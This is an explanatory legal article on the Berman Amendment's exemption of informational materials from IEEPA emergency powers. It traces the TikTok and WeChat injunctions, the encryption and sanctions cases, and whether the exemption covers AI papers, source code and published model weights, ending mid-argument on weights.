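# The Berman Amendment and Emergency Controls on AI

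## What is the Berman Amendment, and what does it exempt?

The Berman Amendment is a clause of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. It denies the president emergency power over the import and export of "information or informational materials", and is named after Howard Berman, the California congressman who introduced it. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that officials in Washington were considering new controls on Chinese AI models in July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill that included IEEPA as one way to punish firms for copying American models. If a president tried to use IEEPA's emergency powers to restrict the models themselves, the Berman Amendment might prevent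 it.

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the law firm Jenner & Block describes as the model's "numerical parameters" in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Hosted access means using a model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

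The Berman Amendment limits only the authority that IEEPA grants, so it does not restrict what the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) alone. Commerce licenses exports under ECRA and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that it issues under that Act. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that in 2026 the department for the first time treated an AI model itself as an item under these rules, and treated giving someone access to a model as an export.

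### How IEEPA works

IEEPA descends from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA), a wartime law that Congress extended in the 1930s to cover peacetime emergencies. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, recounts that by the 1970s congressional committees had discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress passed IEEPA to rein in the practice, but it has not done so. By January 15, 2024, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under the Act, 39 of which were still in effect, and the average one lasts nearly nine years.

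To use IEEPA, a president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president must consult Congress beforehand where possible, report to it at once, and then report every six months. An executive order then names the target, and an agency, usually the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), turns the order into detailed rules. The Commerce Department did this for the 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat, which rested on an emergency over foreign technology that President Trump had declared in 2019.

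Breaking the rules carries a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it sooner only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

IEEPA's grant of power is very wide. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan multiplied the nine verbs in its main provision ("block", "regulate", "prohibit" and so on) by eleven kinds of transaction, and counted 99 things a president may do about property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in 1997 that such property includes software, in a suit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein over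 an encryption program he had written. The court reasoned that the provision reaches intangible property and indirect foreign interests. An AI developer who wants to resist an IEEPA order will therefore find little help in the grant and will have to look to the exceptions.

*Learning Resources* did not change those exceptions. On February 20, 2026, the Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The majority did not mention the exceptions and declined to define the rest of the president's power over imports, though it gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act allows. In a footnote to his dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress had "calibrated the statute by exempting various categories of goods", so IEEPA tariffs could not reach those goods either. His footnote does not settle what counts as informational material. Since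 a ban on a foreign model is not a tariff, the decision leaves the president's power to impose one roughly unchanged.

### Why Congress acted in 1988 and again in 1994

As first enacted, IEEPA exempted personal communications and humanitarian donations but not publications. Customs officers seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, and Treasury rules limited how Americans could pay for materials from Cuba. Berman's amendment, which Congress passed in August 1988 as part of a large trade act, removed the president's power to restrict such materials. It applied to both existing and new sanctions. TWEA has a parallel limit, which matters for Cuba because Congress let the older embargoes continue under that law when it wrote IEEPA.

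Treasury then read the new clause narrowly, and Congress rewrote it in 1994. House and Senate negotiators wrote in their conference report, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, that the 1988 clause was meant to prevent embargoes from directly or indirectly restricting the import or export of "information that is protected under the First Amendment". The new wording was meant to "facilitate transactions" and activities that accompany the flow of information, "without regard to the type of information, its format, or means of transmission". They expressly mentioned electronic transmission.

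The official text in the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, includes the 1988 wording in a note, so readers can compare the two versions.

| | 1988 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause covers | Named items "or other informational materials" | "any information or informational materials" |
| Named examples | Publications, films, posters, phonograph records, photographs, microfilms, microfiche, tapes | The same eight, plus compact disks, CD ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds |
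| Format | No mention | "regardless of format or medium of transmission" |
| Export controls that defeat the exemption | National security controls | National security controls, and foreign policy controls that promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism |
| Espionage laws | Defeat the exemption | Defeat the exemption |

In 1994, Congress enlarged the class of exempt materials but also let a second set of export controls override the exemption. The new text did not end the disagreement with Treasury, because OFAC still limits the exemption to works already complete at the time of the transaction.

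### The clause, phrase by phrase

The words "directly or indirectly" appear in the opening line of the subsection and apply to all of IEEPA's exemptions. Because of them, an order can violate the clause without mentioning information. A ban on paying for a film or distributing it, for example, can have the same effect as a ban on the film itself. The conferees wrote that Congress had used these words to give the exemption "a broad scope". The text leaves judges to decide how slight an effect can be and still count as indirect regulation, a question some of them had to address in the TikTok cases.

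The Berman Amendment bars the president from regulating the "importation from any country" or "exportation to any country" of informational materials. This exemption is narrower than the power the statute grants, which also covers holding, using and dealing in foreign property. Suppose an order forbade American companies to run a Chinese model that was already on a server in Ohio. The order would not expressly regulate an import. A challenger would have to argue that it restricts imports indirectly, by leaving Americans with nothing they could lawfully do with the model once it arrived. That seems a fair argument, but a challenge to a ban on downloads would not need it.

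The exemption applies "whether commercial or otherwise", so a publisher who sells books abroad has the same protection as a scholar who mails them for free. It also applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", so it covers a download just as it covers a mailed disk. A developer of open-weight models can rely on both phrases, since a release doesn't fall outside the clause merely because it is commercially motivated or purely electronic.

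The amendment then lists twelve examples, introduced by "including but not limited to". Software is not among them, as the government stressed in the Bernstein case, but the omission proves little because Congress deliberately left the list open. The list does include CD ROMs, which people used in 1994 to distribute programs as well as encyclopedias. This is only weak evidence that software is exempt, since the list may refer to the disks only as carriers of text and pictures. Agencies have sometimes defined the examples more precisely. Under a current Treasury rule, *Information or informational materials* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an artwork qualifies only if it falls under one of three headings of the US tariff schedule.

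The clause also gives the president no power to override the exemption for informational materials. Congress set the limits of that exemption in the clause's closing sentence. By contrast, the president can set aside the exemption for donations of food, clothing and medicine by determining, for instance, that the donations would seriously impair the response to the emergency.

### The export-control proviso

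That closing sentence, the export-control proviso, withdraws the exemption from exports that the government controls under two named sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979, the predecessor of ECRA, and from exports involving acts that the espionage laws prohibit. Because the proviso applies only to exports, by its terms it does not affect an American who downloads a model from China, but it could matter a good deal to an American who sends one there.

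Bernstein's case tested how far the proviso reaches. President Clinton had moved nonmilitary encryption products onto the Commerce Department's control list in late 1996, partly under IEEPA. Bernstein argued that the Berman Amendment protected his program. He relied on a canon of interpretation that when one statute incorporates named provisions of another, it adopts them as they stood at the time. Commerce did not control encryption software on April 30, 1994, when Congress last amended the clause, so he argued that the proviso could not cover it.

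The court disagreed. It thought it would be odd for Congress to allow national security controls and then fix the list of controlled items as of a particular date. On its reading, Commerce could regulate anything it had since brought under the two sections, whatever the item's informational content. This let the court uphold Commerce's statutory authority without deciding whether encryption software was informational material. The court also warned that the government still had to respect the First Amendment, which applies whichever statute an agency relies on.

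Treasury has adopted the same reading. Its rule excludes items that were under export control on April 30, 1994 "or that thereafter become" controlled. But one district court's view does not bind other courts, and the law has since changed. In August 2018, Congress repealed both of the named sections but left the proviso's reference to them in place.

### The separate exemption for personal communications

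IEEPA has contained another protection for speech since 1977. The president may not regulate or prohibit any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication", provided it "does not involve a transfer of anything of value". The two exemptions overlap, and litigants tend to plead them together, but they have different limits. The communications exemption covers a letter to a cousin in Tehran, even if nobody would call the letter informational material, and is not subject to the export-control proviso. But because of the condition about value, it does not cover a great deal of commerce that the Berman Amendment protects.

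Bernstein also invoked this exemption, without success. The court called it a "seemingly narrow and simple provision" that did not appear to fit cryptographic software in general, and noted that billions of dollars were potentially at stake in exports of commercial encryption. A company selling access to an AI model would face the same objection. A user who sends messages through a hosted chatbot has a better claim, but would have to explain how an exchange with a machine is a *personal* communication.

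### Protected speech, or any information?

Much of the later argument depends on whether the Berman Amendment covers only what the First Amendment protects, as the conferees' account of 1988 suggests, or "any information", as the text reads.

The case for the narrower reading begins with that account and with the list, which consists mostly of things people make to express something. The Justice Department has taken this view. *Information or informational materials*, its definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, confines the term to "expressive material". The practical worry is that customer databases, bank ledgers and genome files are all information in the everyday sense, and exempting them all whenever they crossed a border would leave IEEPA with much less power over a digital economy. The government similarly argued in the Bernstein case that exempting software would produce absurd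 results.

The wording of the clause counts against this reading. It doesn't mention the First Amendment, and in 1994 Congress added the words "any information" before "informational materials". The conferees' remark that no embargo will restrict protected speech does not imply that embargoes may restrict everything else, and the same report refers to information without regard to type. The proviso also supports a broader reading. The sections it names allowed the president to curtail exports of "goods, technology, or other information", and Congress would hardly have needed to withdraw technical information from the exemption if the exemption had never included it. I would not rely too heavily on that last argument, because technical information can itself be protected speech, and the court in Bernstein's case had already held that source code is.

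The text alone better supports the broader reading, but agencies write the rules that people must follow in the meantime, and at least one agency has adopted the narrower reading.

The choice of reading makes no difference for some AI materials, such as published research papers, which pass either test. Model weights are harder. They are information in the ordinary sense of the word, which might be enough for a court applying the broader reading. Under the narrower reading, whoever invokes the exemption must first show that the weights express something, even though they are a file of numbers that computers run and nobody reads.

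## How did courts apply the exemption to TikTok and WeChat?

In the autumn of 2020, the Trump administration tried to use IEEPA to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat in the United States, and federal trial judges blocked it each time. The judges in the TikTok cases relied on the Berman Amendment, and their opinions are the main guide to how it applies when the government bans services that carry information rather than the information itself.

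### The orders and the banned transactions

On August 6, 2020, President Trump signed two executive orders under IEEPA, one on TikTok and one on WeChat. TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, had more than 100 million American users. WeChat, made by the Chinese company Tencent, combined messaging, social media and payments. In both orders, Trump argued that the app collected large amounts of data about Americans that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain, and that the party might use the app for censorship and disinformation. He told the Secretary of Commerce to identify, within 45 days, which transactions to ban. A week later, he used a separate law on foreign investment to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

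Commerce published its lists on September 18. For TikTok, it prohibited:

- distributing or updating the app through an app store, from September 27;
- hosting that enables the app to function, from November 12;
- content delivery services, which keep copies of material close to viewers so that it loads quickly, from the same date;
- directly contracted arrangements for carrying the app's internet traffic, also from November 12;
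- using TikTok's code, functions or services in other software in the United States, again from November 12.

*U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a similar list for WeChat. That list also banned payments through the app and was to take effect on September 20.

Commerce wrote that the prohibitions applied only to "business-to-business transactions". Americans could still lawfully post videos, but no American company was allowed to host or deliver them. The TikTok cases were therefore mostly about the word "indirectly" in the Berman Amendment.

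### September 27: the app-store ban

TikTok and ByteDance sued on the day the list came out. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a measure while the case continues, and had to show that they would probably win. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols (2020) granted the injunction on September 27, the day the app-store ban was due to start, but blocked only that ban. He wrote that the same reasoning applied to the other four prohibitions, but they were more than six weeks away and could wait for fuller argument.

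The judge readily found that TikTok carried informational materials, because users posted short films, photographs, art and news, all of which are on the statute's list or closely resemble items on it. He also compared TikTok to a news wire, since both mainly carry material to an audience, and noted that the exemption applies regardless of the "medium of transmission". He did not hold that the app's own software was informational material.

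It was harder to show that prohibitions on services also regulated videos. Nichols reasoned that their "purpose and effect" was to reduce the number of Americans on the platform, eventually to zero. An order with that aim regulates what those users send and receive, even if it binds only the companies that serve them.

One of the government's replies was that it had regulated commerce, not speech, because the Commerce Department had taken no action against users and had not banned the import or export of any video. Nichols answered that the statute also forbids indirect regulation, and that Congress would not have written "whether commercial or otherwise" if business transactions fell outside the clause. The second answer is weaker. Those words protect a company that sells films abroad, but they do not show that renting server space counts as trade in films, so Nichols needed the word "indirectly"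 to cover server rentals.

The government also argued that if every service that carries information were exempt, a president facing a real emergency could not stop a hostile state from dominating the country's data services. The government thought it "unfathomable" that Congress had intended this. Nichols conceded that there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the text. He pointed out that Congress had expressly protected news wires, which a foreign adversary could also use to spread misinformation.

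The government had a precedent from the federal appeals court in Washington for the claim that "indirectly" must have limits. Daniel Walsh, who imported political posters, wanted to visit Cuba to inspect printers' work and negotiate with artists, but the Treasury refused him a license to pay for the trip. In *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), Judge Stephen Williams upheld the refusal under the parallel exemption in the Trading with the Enemy Act. Walsh argued that the government could not significantly burden trade in posters. Williams replied that, on that view, Cuba could require every poster buyer to fly on its state airline, pay a fee to the government and buy a large amount of other Cuban goods, and the United States would have to allow it all. He deferred to the Treasury's judgment that travel was "too tangential" to the import of posters.

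Nichols accepted *Walsh* but thought TikTok's case was different. A traveler's hotel bill is only loosely connected to the posters he later ships home, whereas TikTok exists to let people communicate and the prohibitions were meant to stop them. *Walsh* rests partly on courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that practice in 2024 but did not undo earlier decisions that had relied on it.

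The government's last argument was that the flow of Americans' data to China fell under the Espionage Act, and so within the espionage clause of the export-control proviso. Nichols noted that the section the government cited carries life imprisonment or death for passing defense secrets to foreign powers. He found it implausible that the section covered users' films, photos, art or even personal information.

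Nichols also found that the government had probably violated the separate exemption for personal communications. The government had argued that TikTok users' messages involve a "transfer of anything of value" because the platform profits from them. He observed that, by that logic, a letter would lose its protection because it brings business to the mail carrier.

### October 30: the users' case

The next ruling came in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a suit by three people who made a living from TikTok, including the comedian Douglas Marland. Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked all five prohibitions nationwide. She explained that a narrower order would not have worked because hosting companies serve the app as a whole and cannot keep it running only for three creators and their followers.

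Beetlestone agreed that the videos were informational materials, calling them "expressive and informative". By then the government had refined its main argument, claiming that an order violates the exemption only if informational materials are its "intended object". It argued that the object here was TikTok's commercial dealings and that any effect on videos was incidental.

She rejected the test outright. Before 1988, she wrote, courts had routinely upheld embargoes that hampered the exchange of publications, reasoning that the harm was incidental to a broader commercial purpose. Congress added "directly or indirectly" to take that power away, so the government was asking her to restore the rule that Congress had repealed. She focused instead on the effect of the November prohibitions, which would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with each other and with over 600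 million users worldwide. The government suggested that the app might only slow down at first, but its lawyers had earlier told her that the prohibitions would "actually prevent users from using the app".

The government pressed Beetlestone on the limits of her effects-based test, arguing that it would cripple asset freezes, the best-known use of IEEPA. If the Treasury freezes a foreign publisher's bank accounts, for example, Americans can no longer buy its books. Beetlestone answered that Congress had deliberately weakened the power to that extent, though some freezes might burden information so "tangentially" that the exemption would not apply. She admitted that the line may not always be clear, but thought the exemption plainly applied to the TikTok ban. Her answer works well for TikTok but gives later judges little guidance on closer cases.

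She answered the complaint that she was creating an "IEEPA-free zone" by saying that Congress had created it. She also declined to apply OFAC's fully-created rule to a platform whose videos reach a mass audience, although a federal appeals court had upheld the rule in *United States v. Amirnazmi*.

### December 7: all five prohibitions again

Nichols then returned to the four prohibitions he had left for later. Beetlestone's order already protected TikTok, but the government had appealed it, and TikTok could have permanently lost users in a gap between the two injunctions. Nichols blocked all five prohibitions in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. By then the government no longer disputed that TikTok's content was informational material or that it crossed borders.

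This time he agreed with the government that purpose matters. He reasoned that "regulate" and "prohibit" are verbs that need an object, and that "directly" and "indirectly" describe how a regulator reaches that object. An order indirectly regulates information if the government aims, at least in part, to control information by acting on something else. If the government has only other aims, any burden on information is incidental and the exemption does not apply. He drew this partly from *Walsh*, where the Treasury's stated goals were to deny Cuba hard currency and to make a political statement against its regime.

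The government still lost because of how its own documents described its goals. The goals in Trump's order and the Commerce Department's decision memorandum were to keep Americans' data from reaching China and Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. Propaganda is information on any reading, and the memorandum had defined the data to include "text, images, video, and audio", which describes everything on TikTok. The government's lawyers tried to narrow the goal to commercial transactions and data security, but Nichols held them to what officials had written when they made the decision.

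He illustrated the test with the *New York Times*. Shutting down the paper for smuggling drugs along with its newspapers might not count as indirect regulation of news, but shutting it down to keep out Russian propaganda would violate the exemption, even if the government only forbade banks, ink suppliers and web hosts to deal with the company.

### Effect or purpose?

The two judges reached the same result using tests that would lead to different outcomes in another case. Suppose a president bans an app solely because it records users' locations, and no official document mentions what people post. Beetlestone would probably still block the order if it stopped Americans from exchanging videos. Under Nichols's December test, the government would have a good chance of winning. He hinted at this when he wrote that the government "may have lawful paths available" if it had different aims.

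On appeal, the government tried to fit its case to his test. The sanctions lawyers Jeydel and Egan (2021) quote its brief in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*. The brief said that the real concern was metadata such as location and browsing history, and that users could post the same videos on other platforms or on TikTok's website. The first point is serious, but it came too late because the record already mentioned propaganda and video. The second is less persuasive because the exemption applies to any medium, whether or not another is available.

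Beetlestone's test fits the history better. The payment rule that helped prompt the amendment let Cuban publications in but required payment into blocked accounts that the seller could not use, and *Walsh* treats it as the model of indirect regulation. Yet the rule was part of an embargo meant to deny Cuba hard currency, so its effect on publications looks incidental under a strict purpose test. Nichols addressed this by noting that the rule expressly mentioned informational materials, but a careful drafter could omit that mention.

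His test sets a limit that judges can apply, and it builds on an appeals court decision that bound him. But it risks rewarding officials for choosing their words well. The Reporters Committee's *Marland v. Trump* (2021) summarizes the press-freedom group's brief, which warned the appeals court that the government's reading would let it ban a particular newspaper.

### The WeChat case rested on the First Amendment

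Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat prohibitions on September 19, before either TikTok ruling. Her decision was not about the Berman Amendment, although people often group it with the TikTok cases.

Beeler found "serious questions" about whether the ban violated the First Amendment. In her circuit, such questions can support an injunction without a showing of probable success if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor and the other requirements are met. The evidence of hardship was clear. China blocks the main Western apps, and many of WeChat's 19 million regular American users speak limited English, so they had no real substitute. One plaintiff ran a mental-health charity whose 400-odd clients, many of them elderly, depended on WeChat. Beeler accepted that China's activities raised significant security concerns, but found "scant little evidence" that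 banning WeChat for everyone would address them. The government could have barred the app from official devices instead, as Australia had done with its defense agency.

The users also argued that the ban exceeded the president's power under IEEPA, but they relied on the exemption for personal communications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disposed of the claim in one short paragraph. Beeler wrote that she could not yet conclude from "the record and the arguments" that the users would probably succeed in showing that removing support for the app "prohibits personal communication". She did not discuss indirect regulation. She quoted the Berman Amendment when she set out the statute, but did not apply it.

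So she neither accepted nor rejected the argument that prevailed in the TikTok cases. Her doubts about the other exemption are hard to reconcile with Nichols's ruling eight days later, since private messages on WeChat seem a more natural example of personal communication than public videos on TikTok. The most likely explanation is that the parties had concentrated on the Constitution and given her little argument about the exemptions.

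### Weak precedents

Lawyers can cite the TikTok rulings, but no other court has to follow them. Trial judges issued them based on predictions of who would win, and the cases never reached a final judgment. Beetlestone only had to find that the users had a "reasonable probability" of success, which in her circuit may be below 50 percent.

Nichols's December order had a second basis. Commerce had scheduled a ban that would take effect even if ByteDance sold TikTok's American business, and had not considered imposing the ban only if the sale failed. Nichols thought this probably made the decision arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act, and that this flaw was enough for an injunction even without the Berman Amendment.

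The government appealed the injunctions, and the appeals might have settled what "indirectly" means. But President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, and the Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023) records that the parties then dropped the cases before any appeals court had ruled. Two judges with different theories both concluded that a president probably cannot use IEEPA to close a video-sharing platform when one stated aim is to control what people see there. That shared conclusion is more secure than the reasoning behind it. Because the status of the videos was never in serious doubt, the rulings offer little guidance on material that is less obviously like a film or a newspaper.

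### Congress bans what the president could not

The Congressional Research Service also reports that some members of Congress responded with bills to remove the two exemptions. In April 2024 Congress instead passed a separate statute, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It prohibits providing services to "distribute, maintain, or update" an app that a foreign adversary controls, wording close to that of Commerce's app-store ban. The Act names TikTok and ByteDance, and gave them 270 days to arrange a sale that would end Chinese control. It also gives the president a power, separate from IEEPA, to designate other apps that pose a significant security threat, if users share content on them and they have more than a million monthly users.

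TikTok therefore had to challenge this law on constitutional grounds. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act as it applied to the company. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but found the law content-neutral, because Congress could justify it by the need to keep the data of 170 million Americans from China, regardless of what they posted. It stressed that the holding was narrow. It mentioned the 2020 injunctions only as background and had no reason to interpret the Berman Amendment, which does not bind Congress.

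The data argument had failed under IEEPA but succeeded here because the legal question was different. Under the First Amendment, a court weighs the burden on speech against the government's reasons, and a strong enough security interest can prevail. The Berman Amendment does not call for this weighing. As Beetlestone put it, Congress had "already performed a balancing act" when it wrote the exemption. Congress was free to strike a different balance for TikTok in 2024.

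## Does the exemption cover AI research, code and model weights?

The Berman Amendment almost certainly covers a finished research paper about AI. Published source code has a good claim to the exemption, and published weights have a weaker one. If courts accept the Treasury's rules, the exemption probably won't cover a model or an answer that an American company makes to order for one foreign customer. The nearest precedents concern encryption programs, chemical-engineering software and legal advice, so applying them to AI requires arguing by analogy.

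### Finished papers and work in progress

A finished paper qualifies however courts read the exemption. An American may therefore read a paper by a sanctioned Chinese laboratory, or post one where Iranians can download it, regardless of any IEEPA order. The export-control proviso is unlikely to change this. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that the EAR generally do not cover software or data that its owner has published without restrictions.

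OFAC's rules deny the exemption to unfinished papers, because they exclude materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a brief by lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), counts at least 14 sanctions regulations with this rule. The rule is meant to separate information from services. Without some such distinction, an engineer could design a chemical plant for a sanctioned country and claim the exemption by calling the drawings a publication.

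But the statute does not mention completion, and one of its own examples fits the rule badly. A newspaper that subscribes to a news wire pays for stories about events that have not happened yet. OFAC's rules similarly let Americans prepay for subscriptions to widely circulated magazines. In practice, the rule seems to depend more on whether material is mass-market or custom than on whether it is already complete.

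A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2011 in *United States v. Amirnazmi*. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, had dealt with Iranian companies over planning software and technical help, and argued that the exemption protected the software. The court deferred to OFAC's interpretation of the statute. The ACLU argues in its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that courts no longer owe OFAC this deference because the Supreme Court has abandoned the practice. *Amirnazmi* still binds trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but judges elsewhere can interpret the statute for themselves.

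In 2003 OFAC applied the rule to scholarly publishing, telling the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large publisher of computing journals, that it needed a license to edit papers by authors in Iran. OFAC regarded correcting a manuscript as a service to its author. In April 2004 it accepted that the institute's peer review and copy-editing were lawful, but still objected to heavier editing and co-writing. Publishers and writers sued that September. In December OFAC issued a general license, which publishers could use without applying, covering the ordinary work of publishing authors from Cuba, Iran and Sudan. The license excluded dealings with those countries' governments, but not with their universities.

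OFAC thus allowed the practice by license but kept its reading of the exemption. An AI conference whose reviewers write comments for an author in Tehran can probably rely on the license. But the Treasury can withdraw a license, unlike the exemption, which Congress wrote. Sanctions on a particular laboratory might also come with no license for publishing. Reviewers' comments would then be an obvious case for applying the fully-created rule, because they do not exist when the paper arrives.

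Speaking at a conference is riskier. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, gave a presentation at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea, and prosecutors charged him with conspiring to provide services there without approval. In *United States v. Griffith*, Judge Castel (2021) refused to dismiss the charge. He held that the exemption would protect the presentation only if Griffith had fully created it by the day he gave it, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Speaking of blockchain technology*. Prosecutors accepted that a conference talk could qualify in principle. But Griffith had also answered specific technical questions from people he understood to work for the North Korean government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions*. He was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

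An AI researcher who sends finished slides to a sanctioned country is therefore in a much better legal position than one who also answers questions about them, though the answers may add nothing to the slides.

### Materials and services in the International Criminal Court cases

The government restated its position in 2025 in lawsuits over sanctions on the International Criminal Court. President Trump had used IEEPA that February to sanction the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and to forbid Americans from providing "services" for his benefit. Two law professors who had advised and trained Khan's staff, Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis, stopped that work and sued.

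In *Rona v. Trump*, Judge Furman (2025) recounts the government's argument that the exemption covers materials "widely circulated in a standardized format" but not "bespoke" ones. The government contrasted "fixed, standardized forms of information" with training, which is interactive. It also conceded that the order might bar someone from sending a legal brief written at Khan's specific request and in coordination with him. A brief is finished before it is sent, so on this view the reason for writing it can matter as much as whether it is complete.

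That would seriously limit AI research. Suppose an American publishes a method for testing whether a model is safe, and a sanctioned laboratory asks for a version adapted to its own model. The two versions might contain much the same information, but the government could treat the adapted one as a service.

No judge in these cases has decided whether the government is right about the exemption. In 2021, a judge hearing a challenge to an earlier version of the order held the exemption claim premature, because the order included a promise to follow "applicable law" and she could only speculate that OFAC would break it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued in a similar suit by two human rights advocates, expresses the same doubt and does not decide the claim. Rona and Davis dropped their exemption claim after OFAC's regulations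 expressly incorporated the exemption.

This makes it harder to challenge an AI order before breaking it. The government can write the exemption into the order, read it narrowly, and then argue that no violation has occurred yet. In the Maine case, the government argued that the order and the regulations already exempt informational materials (*Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The ACLU objected that the government had never acknowledged that the plaintiffs' work qualified. TikTok avoided this problem because the Commerce Department had published a list of exactly what it would ban.

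The advocates won on the First Amendment instead. Furman found that the order restricted speech because of its content, since the professors could speak freely unless their words helped Khan. The government therefore had to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It could not, because the order also banned help with investigations that the United States had supported, such as those into crimes in Ukraine and Sudan. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a judge in Washington blocked the order's enforcement as applied to Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert. The judge in Maine has refused to dismiss the advocates' case, according to *Smith v. Trump*, the ACLU's page on the suit.

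AI researchers could make the same constitutional argument, but their success would be less certain. In 2010 the Supreme Court applied the same demanding test to a ban on training terrorist groups and upheld the ban, based on evidence that included findings by Congress. A ban on helping a foreign military laboratory train a more capable model would be easier to defend than a ban on all advice to a prosecutor, because helping the laboratory would itself create the danger.

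### Source code and the encryption cases

Disputes over encryption in the 1990s tested whether the exemption covered software. The Export Administration Act had lapsed in August 1994, and the president was keeping the EAR in force through an IEEPA emergency. If source code was informational material, the government's power to require a license to export it was in doubt.

Daniel Bernstein set out his encryption method, Snuffle, in an academic paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1997, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected his exemption claim, relying on the export-control proviso. She added in an endnote that agencies had already controlled many software products by April 1994, so there was "no support for the contention that software generally would fall within the exemption".

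The logic of that endnote is doubtful, though opponents of an exemption for AI models could quote it. If the government controlled some programs in 1994, the proviso removed those programs from the exemption, but this does not show that the exemption never covered uncontrolled programs. Patel also did not need the remark to reach her result.

Bernstein still won. Patel held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that they lacked the safeguards the First Amendment demands. The rules set no deadline once an application reached the president, allowed no appeal to a court and gave officials no standards for deciding. The government had stressed that encryption code is functional. Patel agreed but called it "functional speech", because programmers also use code to express ideas to one another. Her court therefore treated the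 program as both protected speech and something IEEPA allowed the government to regulate.

Philip Karn's case raised the question of format more directly. In 1994, the State Department ruled that the book *Applied Cryptography* was free of its controls, though an appendix printed encryption source code. It then required a license for a diskette that Karn said contained the same code. Karn showed that a person could scan the printed code and run it, but he had to correct errors five times before it worked. The government used his account as evidence that encryption spreads more easily on diskettes than in books.

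That may be a sensible reason to control diskettes, but it is hard to reconcile with a statute that protects information "regardless of format". The Justice Department answered in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that the exemption does not protect software at all. It relied partly on the list of examples, as the government had in Bernstein's case. It also argued that if source code were informational material, IEEPA could not support export controls on any source code, or on what the EAR call "technology", meaning unpublished technical information, such as how to build nuclear facilities or supercomputers. Congress had expected presidents to use IEEPA to maintain these controls, so, the Department argued, it could not have meant to disable them.

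The last point is the department's best, but the department weakened it by arguing elsewhere in its brief that the proviso preserves controls for national security, nonproliferation and antiterrorism. Those include the controls it was most worried about losing, so a court could exempt source code in general without exempting nuclear designs. The department's last point is stronger today, because Congress has since repealed the sections that the proviso names.

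Published AI code has a better claim to the exemption than Snuffle had. OFAC's Iran rules withhold the exemption from exports of software that is subject to the EAR, but most published software is not subject to the EAR. Encryption software was an exception because the 1996 rules controlled it even after publication. Unless Commerce makes a similar exception for AI code, training code that a researcher has posted publicly is hard to distinguish from a technical article.

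### Published weights

The argument for exempting open weights has four premises:

1. A file of weights is information, because it records in numbers what a model has learned in training.
2. The exemption covers "any information", so the file need not resemble a book or a film.
3. The exemption applies regardless of format, and nobody can read a CD ROM or a tape without a machine, so it does not matter that people cannot read the weights.
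4. When an American downloads weights from a Chinese site, or publishes weights that people abroad download, the file crosses a border as an import or an export.

If all four are true, the president can't use IEEPA to ban the transfer, unless the proviso applies to an export. The first and fourth are fairly safe assumptions. The dispute is about the second and third, and about whether function should matter.

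Opponents can accept that a CD ROM needs a machine and still distinguish it from model weights. A player reproduces a song or an encyclopedia article that somebody composed, while a computer running a model produces new text that depends on the user's question. On this view, weights are closer to a machine part than to a recording, so they fall outside the narrower reading of "information".

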